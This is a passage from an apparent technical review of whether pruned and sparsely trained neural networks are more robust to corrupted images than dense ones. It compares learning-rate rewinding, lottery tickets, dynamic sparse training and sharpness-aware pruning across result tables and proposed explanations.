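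Jin and colleagues ran the missing comparison between pruned networks and dense ones trained for just as long, but only on clean images. They used learning-rate rewinding without the pruning, so the learning rate rose and fell on the same schedule. On standard datasets, the resulting dense networks matched or beat the best pruned ones. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the dense network was indistinguishable from pruned ones until pruning had removed about 99% of the weights. The repeated schedule may itself be useful. *Reproducibility Study* (2021), which repeated experiments by Renda and colleagues, likens learning-rate rewinding to cyclical learning rates, an existing training technique.

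When some of the training labels were wrong, however, the pruned networks did better than the long-trained dense ones in nine of 13 tests. CIFAR-10-C has corrupted test images, not wrong training labels, so it isn't obvious which of the two results applies. But if learning-rate rewinding has higher clean accuracy because of long training, and higher accuracy on corrupted images only as a result, then a dense network with the same training should be about as robust. The training schedule would then be a third factor behind the apparent link between pruning and robustness.

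This explanation works less well for edge-popup and biprop. They train for 250 epochs instead of 160, but that training never changes a weight.

### A test with equal training

In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) compared dense networks with pruned networks called lottery tickets. To make a ticket, Kim trained a dense network, removed the smallest weights in one step, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained them again. Kim trained the dense networks and the tickets for 200 epochs each. The table shows the results on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C.

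| Network and sparsity | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Dense, corrupted (%) | Ticket, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 50% | +0.01 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| ResNet-18, 80% | −0.16 | 65.7 | 64.1 |
| ResNet-18, 90% | −0.49 | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | −1.24 | 65.7 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-34, 80% | −0.07 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| WideResNet-28-2, 80% | −1.17 | 65.2 | 61.7 |

These tests used only four corruptions, two of them noise. In a separate experiment with all 15 corruptions, ResNet-18 tickets at 80% sparsity scored 71.3%, compared with 72.4% for the dense networks. At 50% sparsity, the tickets and dense networks scored about the same.

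Which weights were kept also made little difference. Kim trained networks with random masks that removed the same share of each layer as the ticket's mask. On the 15 corruptions, these networks scored 70.8% at 80% sparsity, half a point below the tickets, and 72.1% at 50% sparsity, slightly above them.

Kim's results are compatible with the earlier ones because Kim used a different pruning procedure. Diffenderfer and colleagues had already found that pruning in one step loses most of the benefit, even with rewinding. Kim also tested repeated pruning, but with only two rounds of 20 fine-tuning epochs each, and it too ended about a point below the dense networks at 80% sparsity. So a single round of pruning and retraining isn't enough to make a network more robust. We don't yet know whether a network pruned over many rounds would still be more robust than a dense network trained for just as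 long.

### Adding altered training images and combining networks

The highest scores in the 2021 paper depend heavily on AugMix, a training method that applies random chains of alterations to each image and blends the results with the original. AugMix leaves out alterations that overlap with the test corruptions. It raised the dense ResNet-18 from 73.7% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10-C. Pruning that network to 95% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding added only 0.4 points.

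The best single network was a WideResNet-18 with 96% of its weights removed, again by learning-rate rewinding with AugMix. It reached 91.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Diffenderfer and colleagues report that it beat a dense ResNeXt-29 trained with AugMix, then among the best methods that used no outside training data, by more than two points. Some of that lead comes from starting with a bigger network, since the dense WideResNet-18 with AugMix scored 89.3%, about 1.9 points below the pruned version.

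They then combined pruned networks into ensembles called CARD-Decks. Half the networks in each deck were trained with AugMix and half on images with added random noise. The simpler decks average all the networks' predictions. The adaptive decks use only the networks whose training images most resemble the batch of test images.

The best deck had six WideResNet-18 networks at 95% sparsity, which together have 30% as many weights as one dense network. It scored 96.8% on clean images and 92.75% on corrupted ones. The previous record holder, a single network that used extra data and nearly twice as much memory, scored 94.93% and 92.17%. On CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes, the best deck raised the record from 65.14% to 71.3%. These were records in 2021 and are a poor guide to the best results today.

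Choosing networks adaptively raised accuracy on corrupted images by a percentage point in decks of two, but by only 0.05 points in the six-network deck that set the record. Much of the decks' improvement probably came from averaging, which tends to help dense networks too. The paper's tables show that pruning reduces the resources an ensemble needs, but they compare the decks with single dense networks rather than dense ensembles, so they don't show whether pruning makes an ensemble more robust.

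The binary networks may be more useful than the record holder on a device with very little memory. Six edge-popup networks scored 95.3% on clean images and 90.6% on corrupted ones, and needed 1.67 megabytes in total. The dense WideResNet-18 with AugMix scored 95.6% and 89.3%, and needed about 179 megabytes. Saving that much memory in practice would require specialised hardware.

### Larger images and new kinds of text

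Diffenderfer and colleagues experimented only on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their results don't show whether the gains carry over to ImageNet. The closest evidence comes from Liebenwein and colleagues, who in effect used learning-rate rewinding on ImageNet and found limited harm on average rather than a gain.

Kim also tested two modern networks, pretrained on other images, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with full-sized pictures, using Gaussian noise as the only corruption. At 50% sparsity, tickets from a ConvNeXt-Tiny were more accurate on noisy images than the dense network (97.3% vs. 96.6%), while tickets from a ViT-Tiny were less accurate than theirs (95.8% vs. 96.5%). These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they don't show a general advantage.

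In *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) tested whether a ticket found on one kind of data is still useful after retraining on another. The task was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with 20,000 training reviews in each of five categories: books, electronics, films, CDs and home goods. The researchers found a mask in one category, applied it to a fresh network, and trained that network on another category. Because the network is trained on the new category, this measures whether the mask transfers, not how well a finished network performs on unfamiliar text.

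Masks from the book and electronics reviews did 3–5% worse than a ticket found directly in the new category, at sparsities up to 90%. Masks from the CD reviews did better than the new category's own tickets, even above 99% sparsity, which the researchers couldn't explain. Starting the surviving weights from new random values instead of their original ones made little difference until sparsity reached about 96%. Beyond that, networks with new random values became unstable.

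So a mask is only partly tied to the data that produced it, at least when the task stays the same. A bigger change in the data can reduce performance more. In *On the Transferability of Winning Tickets in Non-Natural Image Datasets* (2020), tickets found on ordinary photographs did worse on biomedical images than tickets found on biomedical images.

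## Do networks trained sparse from the start gain robustness too?

Learning-rate rewinding trains a network about 13 times as long as the dense network it is compared with, which makes the method's gains hard to interpret. A network that is sparse from its first training step avoids this problem because it can train once, for as many epochs as a dense network. In *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared sparse and dense networks this way in nine image and video tests. The sparse networks did better in nearly all of them, but usually by less than a percentage point.

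### How dynamic sparse training works

The simplest way to train a sparse network is to pick a random mask and keep it. This is called static sparse training, and its weakness is that the mask may leave out useful connections. Dynamic sparse training lets the mask change as the network learns:

1. Choose a random mask at the target sparsity and give the remaining weights random starting values.
2. Train those weights in the usual way for a set number of steps.
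3. Drop a fixed share of the connections, namely those with weights closest to zero.
4. Regrow the same number of connections in empty positions.
5. Repeat from step 2 until training ends.

In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a layer with 1,000,000 possible connections would hold 600,000 at 40% sparsity. After every 500 steps, or one pass through the training images, the network replaces about 60,000 connections with others. This happens about 160 times, so over a whole run the network can try most of the possible connections without ever holding more than 60% of them at once.

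The main methods differ in how they choose the new connections. Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET) chooses them at random. RigL, short for "Rigging the Lottery", uses gradients. Suppose neuron i receives the weighted sum aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is input j. The gradient of the training loss L with respect to one weight is then

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂aᵢ) × xⱼ.

This gradient exists even when the connection is missing, that is, when wᵢⱼ is zero. Its size shows how quickly the loss would change if the weight moved away from zero. RigL adds the connections with the largest gradients, so at each update it must also calculate gradients for missing connections. SET avoids this calculation by choosing connections at random, but many of them may prove useless and be removed again.

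Wu and colleagues also tested two variants. MEST keeps extra connections early in training and gradually removes them. GraNet starts below its target sparsity (at 20% on CIFAR-10) and removes more connections than it regrows until it reaches the target.

### Nine comparisons with dense training

The table shows the percentage accuracy on corrupted data of sparse networks that use gradients to choose which connections to regrow. ImageNet-C̄ applies ten kinds of corruption to ImageNet, chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-3DCC applies 11 kinds that are more realistic, such as camera motion and poor focus. The researchers also applied 16 corruptions to UCF101, which contains about 13,000 video clips of 101 kinds of human action.

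| Test data | Network | Sparsity | Dense | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG16 | 40% | 73.32 | 73.64 | 73.47 | 73.32 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet34 | 40% | 51.65 | 52.56 | 52.56 | 51.78 |
| TinyImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.42 | 16.46 | 16.50 | 15.82 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet50 | 10% | 38.38 | 38.70 | 38.64 | 38.72 |
| ImageNet-C̄ | ResNet50 | 10% | 40.38 | 41.44 | 40.50 | 41.07 |
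| ImageNet-3DCC | ResNet50 | 10% | 43.62 | 44.08 | 43.87 | 44.46 |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT-base | 10% | 54.68 | 54.73 | 55.15 | 54.94 |
| Corrupted UCF101 | 3D ResNet50 | 10% | 51.14 | 52.71 | 53.00 | 53.57 |
| Corrupted UCF101 | I3D | 10% | 53.58 | 55.00 | 56.30 | 55.21 |

Wu and colleagues write that every sparse method beat dense training in every scenario, but GraNet only tied with dense training on CIFAR-10-C. The median gain in the 21 image comparisons is 0.34 points, and the largest is 1.08. The video gains are bigger, from 1.4 to 2.7 points.

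These networks are also much less sparse than the ones Diffenderfer and colleagues pruned. At 10% sparsity, ResNet50 keeps 23.0 million of its 25.6 million weights, and training takes only about 5% fewer calculations. The researchers therefore limit their claim to "low sparsity levels".

The largest gains on ImageNet-C were on noise. Under the most severe Gaussian and impulse noise, the MEST network was nearly 25% more accurate than the dense one in relative terms. Accuracy on such images is usually low, so a large relative gain can be small in absolute terms. Across all 15 corruptions, the same network gained only 0.26 points. Hooker and colleagues' 90% sparse networks, by contrast, lost the most on noise, so low and high sparsity may have opposite effects. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to weaker reliance on fine image detail.

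### Could the gains be chance?

Wu and colleagues trained each network three times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but they don't report how much the runs differed. They mention no repeated runs for ImageNet.

In a similar experiment, *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) trained three dense ResNet-18 networks and found a standard deviation of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10-C. If VGG16 varies as much, its gains of 0 to 0.32 points on that test could easily be luck.

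Another problem is that the table shows only 40% sparsity for the three small-image datasets, although Wu and colleagues tried levels from 30% to 70%. They saw gains across most of that range on CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, but only at some levels, such as 40%, on CIFAR-10-C. Choosing a good level using the same images used to measure the gain makes the gain look larger than it is.

On the other hand, the sparse network did better in 26 of the 27 comparisons. These aren't independent, because the three sparse networks in each row are compared with the same dense one, and three rows appear to use the same ResNet50s. That still leaves seven dense networks, each of which came last or tied for last against three sparse ones. Chance alone would rarely produce that, so the benefit is probably real but small.

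An appendix does report the spread for one experiment, with a small fully connected network on corrupted images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST-C). The dense network scored 19.8 ± 0.3%, and SET at 95% sparsity scored 25.6 ± 0.3%. This gain is far too large to be due to chance, but both networks did poorly, since random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

### Is sparsity just another regulariser?

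Regularisation is any change to training that reduces test error, often by discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely. Removing connections can have this effect, and so can mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images. Wu and colleagues combined the two on CIFAR-100. SET raised accuracy on corrupted images from 51.68% to 52.60% without mixup, but only from 54.75% to 54.93% with it.

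Mixup added three points to the dense network and removed four-fifths of SET's advantage, which suggests that the two methods have largely the same effect. The researchers describe them as complementary because the best score came from using both. Regularisation might also explain the bigger gains on video. UCF101 is a small dataset, and the researchers trained on it from scratch, so the dense networks may have needed more regularisation than they got.

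The results tables don't give clean accuracy for the image and video classifiers, so they don't show whether accuracy on corrupted data rose more than clean accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-v2, a newer collection of ordinary photographs, the dense ResNet50 averaged 71.79% over three subsets, compared with 71.64% for RigL, 71.90% for MEST and 72.13% for GraNet. The four networks are therefore probably about equally accurate on clean images. On ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the dense network scored 37.84% and RigL scored 40.04%. That 2.2-point gain looks like effective robustness, although MEST and GraNet gained only about half a point.

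A smaller experiment measured both clean and corrupted performance on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. At 10% sparsity, SET left clean pixel accuracy almost unchanged (85.66% vs. 85.65%) and raised corrupted pixel accuracy from 76.80% to 77.39%. The overlap between predicted and true regions improved more on clean images (0.76 points) than on corrupted ones (0.49 points). These networks started from a pruned, pretrained network, so they weren't sparse from the start.

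It is also unclear whether changing the mask during training matters. The main experiments don't include a sparse network with a fixed random mask, so they can't separate the effect of having fewer connections from the effect of moving them. *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse* (2022) argues that moving connections may be necessary at extreme sparsity but probably isn't at moderate sparsity. *BARTER* (2026), a newer dynamic method, beat a fixed allocation of the same size by 0.27 to 2.97 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.34 to 0.63 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but those figures are for ordinary test images.

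### Wider networks with the same number of weights

Pruning makes a network sparser and leaves it with fewer weights, and either change could explain why heavily pruned networks are fragile. Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, separated the two by holding the number of weights constant. They made each network wider, then applied a fixed random mask that left as many weights as the original dense network had.

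For instance, doubling the inputs and outputs of a dense layer with 1,000,000 weights creates 4,000,000 possible connections. Keeping 1,000,000 of them makes the layer 75% sparse but leaves it with as many weights as before, so if robustness falls, a loss of weights can't be the cause.

Timpl and colleagues tested a fully connected network with one hidden layer, VGG11 and ResNet18 on corrupted versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the networks became wider and sparser, accuracy on corrupted images rose, then fell at extreme sparsity. The rise was clear across corruption types on both CIFAR datasets, and it came at lower sparsity on MNIST. Accuracy on the worst-classified class didn't fall, whereas Hooker and colleagues found uneven losses after ordinary pruning. Timpl and colleagues conclude that the fragility in earlier studies came from lost capacity, not from sparsity.

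They attribute the decline at extreme sparsity to weak connections between layers. The fully connected network shows how this can happen. On MNIST, its original version has 128 hidden neurons, each with 784 inputs and 10 outputs. The widest version tested has 32,768 hidden neurons, so it can keep only one connection in 256. If both layers lose the same share, the average hidden neuron has three incoming connections, and about 96% of hidden neurons can't affect the answer because they have no connection to any output.

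The researchers also made networks deeper instead of wider, by duplicating layers. Robustness again rose and then fell, but deeper networks lost their connectivity sooner. VGG networks were hard to train when only about 10% of the weights remained. This affected ResNets less, probably because their skip connections carry signals past a layer even when it has few weights left.

The experiment has limits. The VGG and ResNet networks in the width tests started at a quarter of their usual width, so they had plenty of room to improve. Clean and corrupted accuracy rose and fell together, so the results show no sign of effective robustness. Each corruption result is an average over only three networks, each tested on a random sample of 1,000 test images. At 70% accuracy, the sampling error for 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, so small differences between neighbouring sparsity levels mean little.

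The wider networks have more neurons but no more weights, so the result is good evidence that a fixed number of weights can work better when spread over a wider network. It doesn't show that removing weights from a given network helps, which is what Wu and colleagues tested.

### Choosing the mask before training

A third option, besides a random mask or a constantly changing one, is to use the training data to choose a good mask before training and then keep it fixed. SNIP, one such method, scores each untrained weight by |w × ∂L/∂w|, an estimate of how much the loss would change without that weight.

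Image classifiers trained sparse from the start have shown no clear gain in robustness. In *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022) compared a dense ResNet18 with versions pruned by eight methods, using three runs of each. Most methods left accuracy on CIFAR-10-C about the same. At high sparsity, methods that prune during training did slightly better than those that prune before it. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect this difference in *No Free Prune*. They argue that a sparse network can fit noisy examples robustly only if its mask depends heavily on the data, and that masks chosen before training probably contain less information about the data.

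Liang, Bell and colleagues (2024) reported a more positive result for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in *Pruning Unrolled Networks (PUN) at Initialization for MRI Reconstruction Improves Generalization*. MRI scans are faster if the scanner takes fewer measurements, but software then has to fill in the gaps to produce an image. The study used MoDL, which alternates between cleaning up the image with a neural network and correcting it to match the scanner's measurements.

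Their method, PUN-IT, gives each weight a probability of being kept. It first leaves the weights at their random starting values and adjusts the probabilities until masks drawn from them give good reconstructions of the training scans, much like edge-popup. It then keeps the 3% of weights with the highest probabilities and trains them.

The researchers trained all the networks on knee scans at 4× acceleration, which uses roughly a quarter of the full measurements, and tested them at 4× and 8×. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (dB), where higher is better and one extra decibel means about 21% less squared error.

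| Network | Weights kept | 4× (as in training) | 8× (shifted) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 34.20 | 31.75 | 2.45 |
| Pruned during training | 5% | 33.67 | 30.43 | 3.24 |
| Pruned after training | 5% | 33.93 | 30.98 | 2.95 |
| Pruned before training (PUN-IT) | 3% | 34.69 | 32.72 | 1.97 |

PUN-IT beat the dense network by 0.49 dB under the training conditions and by 0.97 dB under the shift. It also did better when networks trained on healthy and routine brain scans were tested on a dataset with unfamiliar pathologies, including at 8× acceleration and with added noise. The networks pruned during or after training did worse than the dense one on both knee tests, so small size alone can't explain the gain.

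The better score at 4× would predict part of the improvement under shift. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) found a strong correlation between MRI networks' performance on familiar and shifted data. If each 1 dB gained on familiar data brings 1 dB on shifted data, about half of the 0.97 dB improvement is effective robustness, but nobody has measured that ratio for this shift. The knee results also don't include a measure of variation between training runs.

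The position of the remaining weights may matter as much as their number. Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2026), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained 120 sparse MRI networks with random masks, SNIP, PUN-IT and RigL. They then deleted a further 10% of the active weights from the main layers of the 60 U-Nets, without retraining. Deleting first from layers that process the image at low resolution always did less harm than deleting first from high-resolution layers. On scans from a different, low-field machine, the difference ranged from 0.35 to 4.44 dB. They compared the sparse networks only with one another and trained each once, so the study can't show whether any of them is more robust than a dense network.

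### Newer sparse training methods

Two other studies from 2026 have the same gap. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, used dynamic sparse training at 99% sparsity on simple image datasets such as MNIST. They compared regrowing connections at random with regrowing those predicted to be useful from the network's existing structure. They use "robustness" to mean tolerance of damage to the trained network. With random regrowth, the networks could lose about 80% of their remaining connections, weakest first, with little loss of accuracy. Losing even 3–10% of the strongest often reduced accuracy to its minimum. They tested neither shifted images nor a dense network, so these results provide little evidence about distribution shift.

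The second study concerns sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights that still work well after small changes. Ordinary training minimises the loss L(w). SAM instead minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) for all changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Each step first finds a harmful change ε to the weights w, then updates the weights using the gradient at w + ε. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. *ZO-SAM* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by estimating the harmful change from a few evaluations of the loss. On a ResNet-32 with a SNIP mask at 90% sparsity, it raised clean accuracy from 92.59% to 93.38% and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 59.60% to 62.70%. The larger gain on corrupted images is promising, but the paper reports the dense network's accuracy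 only on clean images (94.58%).

Ueno and colleagues did include a dense network, also trained with a sharpness-aware method. Their sparse networks began dense and lost weights gradually. As sparsity s increased, they enlarged the search distance ρ in proportion to 1/√(1 − s), making it about 2.2 times its initial value at 80% sparsity. This keeps the average change per original weight roughly constant as weights are removed.

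At 80–90% sparsity, the resulting networks were more robust than those from competing pruning methods, but not more robust than the dense network. At 80% sparsity, they scored 77.81 ± 0.53% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 78.19 ± 0.46% for the dense network. On CIFAR-100-C, they scored 52.63%, compared with 53.37% for the dense network.

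## What makes some sparse networks resist corruption better?

Edge-popup, learning-rate rewinding and dynamic sparse training are very different methods, but all three have produced sparse networks that beat dense ones on corrupted images. Researchers have offered four main explanations: that sparse networks depend less on fine image detail, that the extra training involved in pruning helps, that pruning acts like noise that steers training towards a more stable solution, and that a large learning rate makes a network both robust and easy to prune. More than one may be right, and they needn't all apply to the same procedure.

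### Less use of fine detail

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Wide stripes, which have a low spatial frequency, carry gradual changes such as a sky brightening towards the horizon, while narrow, high-frequency stripes carry fine detail such as fur or film grain. Random noise changes each pixel separately, so it adds a lot of high-frequency content, whereas a change in brightness is almost entirely low-frequency. If a network's answers depend little on high frequencies, noise should harm it less.

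Diffenderfer and colleagues examined this with Fourier heatmaps, which show a network's sensitivity to one frequency at a time. They added a single wave pattern to every test image:

altered image = X + r ε Uᵢⱼ

Here X is the original image, Uᵢⱼ is the wave pattern with frequency (i, j), ε sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The network's error on the altered images gives one point on the map, and repeating the test for every frequency fills in the rest. Low frequencies lie at the centre of the map and high ones at the edges.

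The main maps are for Conv8, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, at 80% sparsity. Edge-popup and biprop reduced the error at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 percentage points. The rewinding methods gave mild to moderate improvements over much of the map. Fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning made the network more sensitive at many frequencies, sometimes raising the error by 10 points. The methods rank roughly the same on CIFAR-10-C, so the gains there aren't specific to the benchmark's 15 corruptions. If sparse networks were robust only because they ignored fine detail, the improvement should appear mainly at the edges of the map, which represent that detail, but for edge-popup and biprop it covers almost the whole map.

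Sparsity also doesn't always make a network less sensitive to high frequencies. Ueno and colleagues used heatmaps to compare the errors of a dense network with those of ResNet-18 networks pruned to 90% sparsity by four methods. Every method raised the average error at both low and high frequencies. At high frequencies, the increases ranged from 0.1% to 15.3% of the dense network's error.

The evidence from dynamic sparse training fits the explanation better. Wu and colleagues used a Fourier transform to remove either the high or the low frequencies from test images, and measured accuracy as they removed larger and larger parts of the spectrum. Their sparse networks were a ResNet34 and an EfficientNet-B0 at 50% sparsity and a ResNet50 at 10%. When the high frequencies were missing, the sparse networks were consistently more accurate than the dense ones. When the low frequencies were missing,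 sparse and dense networks did about equally well, and both were much less accurate than when the high frequencies were missing.

Wu and colleagues conclude that dynamic sparse training reduces a network's use of high frequencies but not low ones. They suggest that this helps by reducing aliasing. When a layer shrinks an image, detail too fine for the smaller grid can reappear as a false coarse pattern. In earlier studies they cite, suppressing high frequencies reduced aliasing and made networks more robust.

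The filtering results could have another explanation. Deleting high frequencies blurs an image, which is itself a corruption, so a network that is more robust for some other reason could also do better on the filtered images. The tie on images without low frequencies is evidence against this explanation, because a generally more robust network should have done better there too. However, accuracy falls so quickly on those images that a small difference might not show.

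The explanation also fits the pattern of gains imperfectly. On ImageNet-C̄, Wu and colleagues saw clear gains on "brownish" noise, which they list among the corruptions with a lot of high-frequency content, but ordinary brown noise has most of its energy at low frequencies.

All of this evidence is correlational, since nobody changed a network's use of fine detail while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would blur some of a dense network's training images until removing high frequencies reduced its accuracy no more than it reduced the sparse network's. If the two networks then did equally well on noisy images, reduced use of fine detail would be enough to explain the gain.

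### Can frequency measures predict which networks are robust?

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues asked more broadly whether any measurable property of a network predicts its accuracy under shift. Some of their measures use the amplitude (strength) and phase (position) of the waves that make up an image. Phase carries most of the recognisable structure, such as where the edges are, so an image stays recognisable when its amplitudes are swapped with another image's but soon becomes unrecognisable when its phases are swapped.

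To measure a network's sensitivity to amplitude, they changed one test image's amplitudes into another's in 100 steps. They recorded how erratically the network's predictions changed along the way, and at which step the predicted class first changed. They did the same for phase. The other measures were clean accuracy, two based on blending the pixels of two images, and one based on how strongly the output reacts to tiny changes in the input.

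The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy on corrupted images each measure explained (R²) among pruned CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over three architectures. The first number in each cell is for clean accuracy and the second is for the best of the seven other measures.

| Corruption | Fine-tuning and gradual pruning | Rewinding | Edge-popup and biprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
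| Pixelation | 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.33 / 0.61 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Impulse noise | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.43 |

The frequency measures work best where clean accuracy is already a good predictor. They explain little about noise, where pruned networks differ most from what clean accuracy predicts. Even the second numbers overstate how well the measures work, because each comes from the best of seven measures, and the best measure changes from cell to cell.

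For edge-popup and biprop under Gaussian noise, the best measure also has the opposite relationship to accuracy from the one expected. Networks whose predictions were more erratic as the phase changed were more accurate on noisy images. The slope for clean accuracy is also negative, so networks that did worse on clean images tended to do better on noisy ones. This would fit with these networks giving up some useful detail in exchange for tolerance of noise, but it is only weak evidence. On CIFAR-10, the amplitude and phase tests changed only the lowest 40% of image frequencies, so they don't measure the use of fine detail.

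The only strong fit came from CLIP, a family of large image models pretrained on a huge dataset. Among 33 CLIP models, sensitivity to phase explained 96% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet, a shifted test set, while clean accuracy explained 48%. But the researchers made all 33 by mixing the weights of pretrained and fine-tuned versions of three networks, so the models are closely related, and none of them is sparse. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe their work as correlational and conclude that no single measure explains robustness in every setting.

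### The training that comes with pruning

A second explanation is that the training that accompanies pruning matters more than the removal of weights. Jin and colleagues found that dense networks trained for a long time matched pruned ones on clean images. They also examined how pruning affects individual training examples.

They gave each example a score early in training:

score = ‖p − y‖₂

Here p is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and y is the correct answer, with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The score is 0.14 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and one other class 0.1, and 1.27 if those two probabilities are swapped. Examples with high scores tend to cause large changes to the weights, so Jin and colleagues call them influential. They sorted the training set into 20 groups by score and compared how well pruned and dense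 networks fitted each group.

At the sparsity that gave the best test accuracy, the pruned networks fitted every group at least as well as the dense network. The improvement was concentrated in the influential examples. The loss on the fifth of examples with the highest scores changed 3.5 to 71 times as much as the loss on the rest, depending on the network and dataset.

Much heavier pruning had the opposite effect on CIFAR-10. A VGG-16 with 99% of its weights pruned fitted the influential examples worse than the dense network but was more accurate on test images. Jin and colleagues suspected that the pruned network had not fitted wrong or ambiguous labels, and their tests with random labels support this. The best pruned networks had a loss 1.38 to 2.97 higher on the randomly labelled images than on the others, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 higher for a dense VGG-16.

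Long training alone gave no such protection. With random labels in the training data, the long-trained dense VGG-16 networks had test errors 3.6 to 34.2 points higher than the pruned ones. Another experiment made dense networks narrower, without the long training. With random labels, these networks came within about two points of the pruned ones, but with ordinary labels they did worse on four of five datasets. Long training therefore seems to account for the better fit to good examples, and small size for the resistance to bad ones. Jin and colleagues argue that small size, rather than pruning in particular, also explains the uneven losses that Hooker and colleagues found.

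These experiments are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than the frequency studies, but they measured only ordinary test error. Testing the same pruned, long-trained and narrow networks on CIFAR-10-C is the missing step, and it would be fairly easy. If the long-trained dense networks match the pruned ones on those corrupted images too, extra training explains the gains from learning-rate rewinding. It can't explain the gains from dynamic sparse training, where both networks train for the same number of epochs. Resistance to bad examples could contribute to those gains, although a network that keeps 90% of its connections has lost little capacity.

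### Pruning as noise

Removing part of a network in the middle of training disrupts it, and the rest of the network has to adapt. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, proposed that this disruption is itself useful. They measured it as

instability = (accuracy just before pruning − accuracy just after) / accuracy just before.

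Instability is the fraction of its test accuracy that a network loses when filters are removed, so a drop from 80% to 60% gives an instability of 0.25. The researchers pruned VGG11 and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several points during training. They varied how many filters they removed at a time and whether they removed the smallest, the largest or random filters first. In total, they always removed 42% of the weights from VGG11 and 46% from ResNet18.

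Less stable pruning led to higher final accuracy. The correlation between stability and test accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Removing the largest filters caused sharp drops in accuracy, but the networks recovered within a few epochs and ended up more accurate than networks that had lost their smallest filters. All the networks of each type lost the same number of weights, so the number removed can't explain the differences. But removing the largest filters lost its advantage when the total removed from ResNet18 rose to 59%.

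They then tested whether pruned weights have to stay removed. In VGG11, they set the largest filters to zero for 50 batches of training images, a small part of one epoch, then let them train again. The final accuracy was about the same as after removing the filters permanently. Zeroing them for one batch wasn't enough. Adding random noise to the weights for 1,105 batches, or about three epochs, also raised accuracy substantially. These results are direct evidence that pruning can improve a network without making it smaller, at least on clean images.

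### From flatness to robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues think the noise works by leading training to a flat solution, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They measured how far they could move the weights in the most sensitive directions before the loss rose by 0.1. Less stable pruning gave flatter networks, and flatter networks were more accurate. This part of their evidence is correlational, and they tested only on uncorrupted images.

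There is a reason to think that flatness could help with corrupted images too. Suppose a corruption adds δ to an image x. The first layer, with weight matrix W, then computes

W(x + δ) = (W + Δ)x, where Δ = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖².

For that one image, the corruption has exactly the same effect as adding Δ to the first layer's weights. A network that tolerates changes to its weights might also tolerate corruption. But Δ is different for every image, while measures of flatness apply the same weight change for all images, so a flat network isn't guaranteed to be robust.

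Bair, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*, put the idea into practice with a method called AdaSAP. It applies sharpness-aware minimisation in three stages:

1. Train a dense, pretrained network further, and protect each channel (the weights that produce one output map) against changes of a different size. The least important channels get the largest changes, so that removing them later does little damage.
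2. Gradually remove the least important channels while this training continues.
3. Train what is left against changes of one fixed size throughout the network.

The next table compares AdaSAP with ordinary training for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Both pruning methods remove the channels with the smallest weights.

| Network | Weights kept | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 77.3 | 42.5 |
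| Ordinary pruning | 76% | 77.3 | 40.7 |
| AdaSAP | 77% | 78.3 | 43.2 |
| Ordinary pruning | 44% | 76.8 | 39.3 |
| AdaSAP | 40% | 77.3 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary pruning | 20% | 73.8 | 35.3 |
| AdaSAP | 20% | 74.6 | 37.3 |

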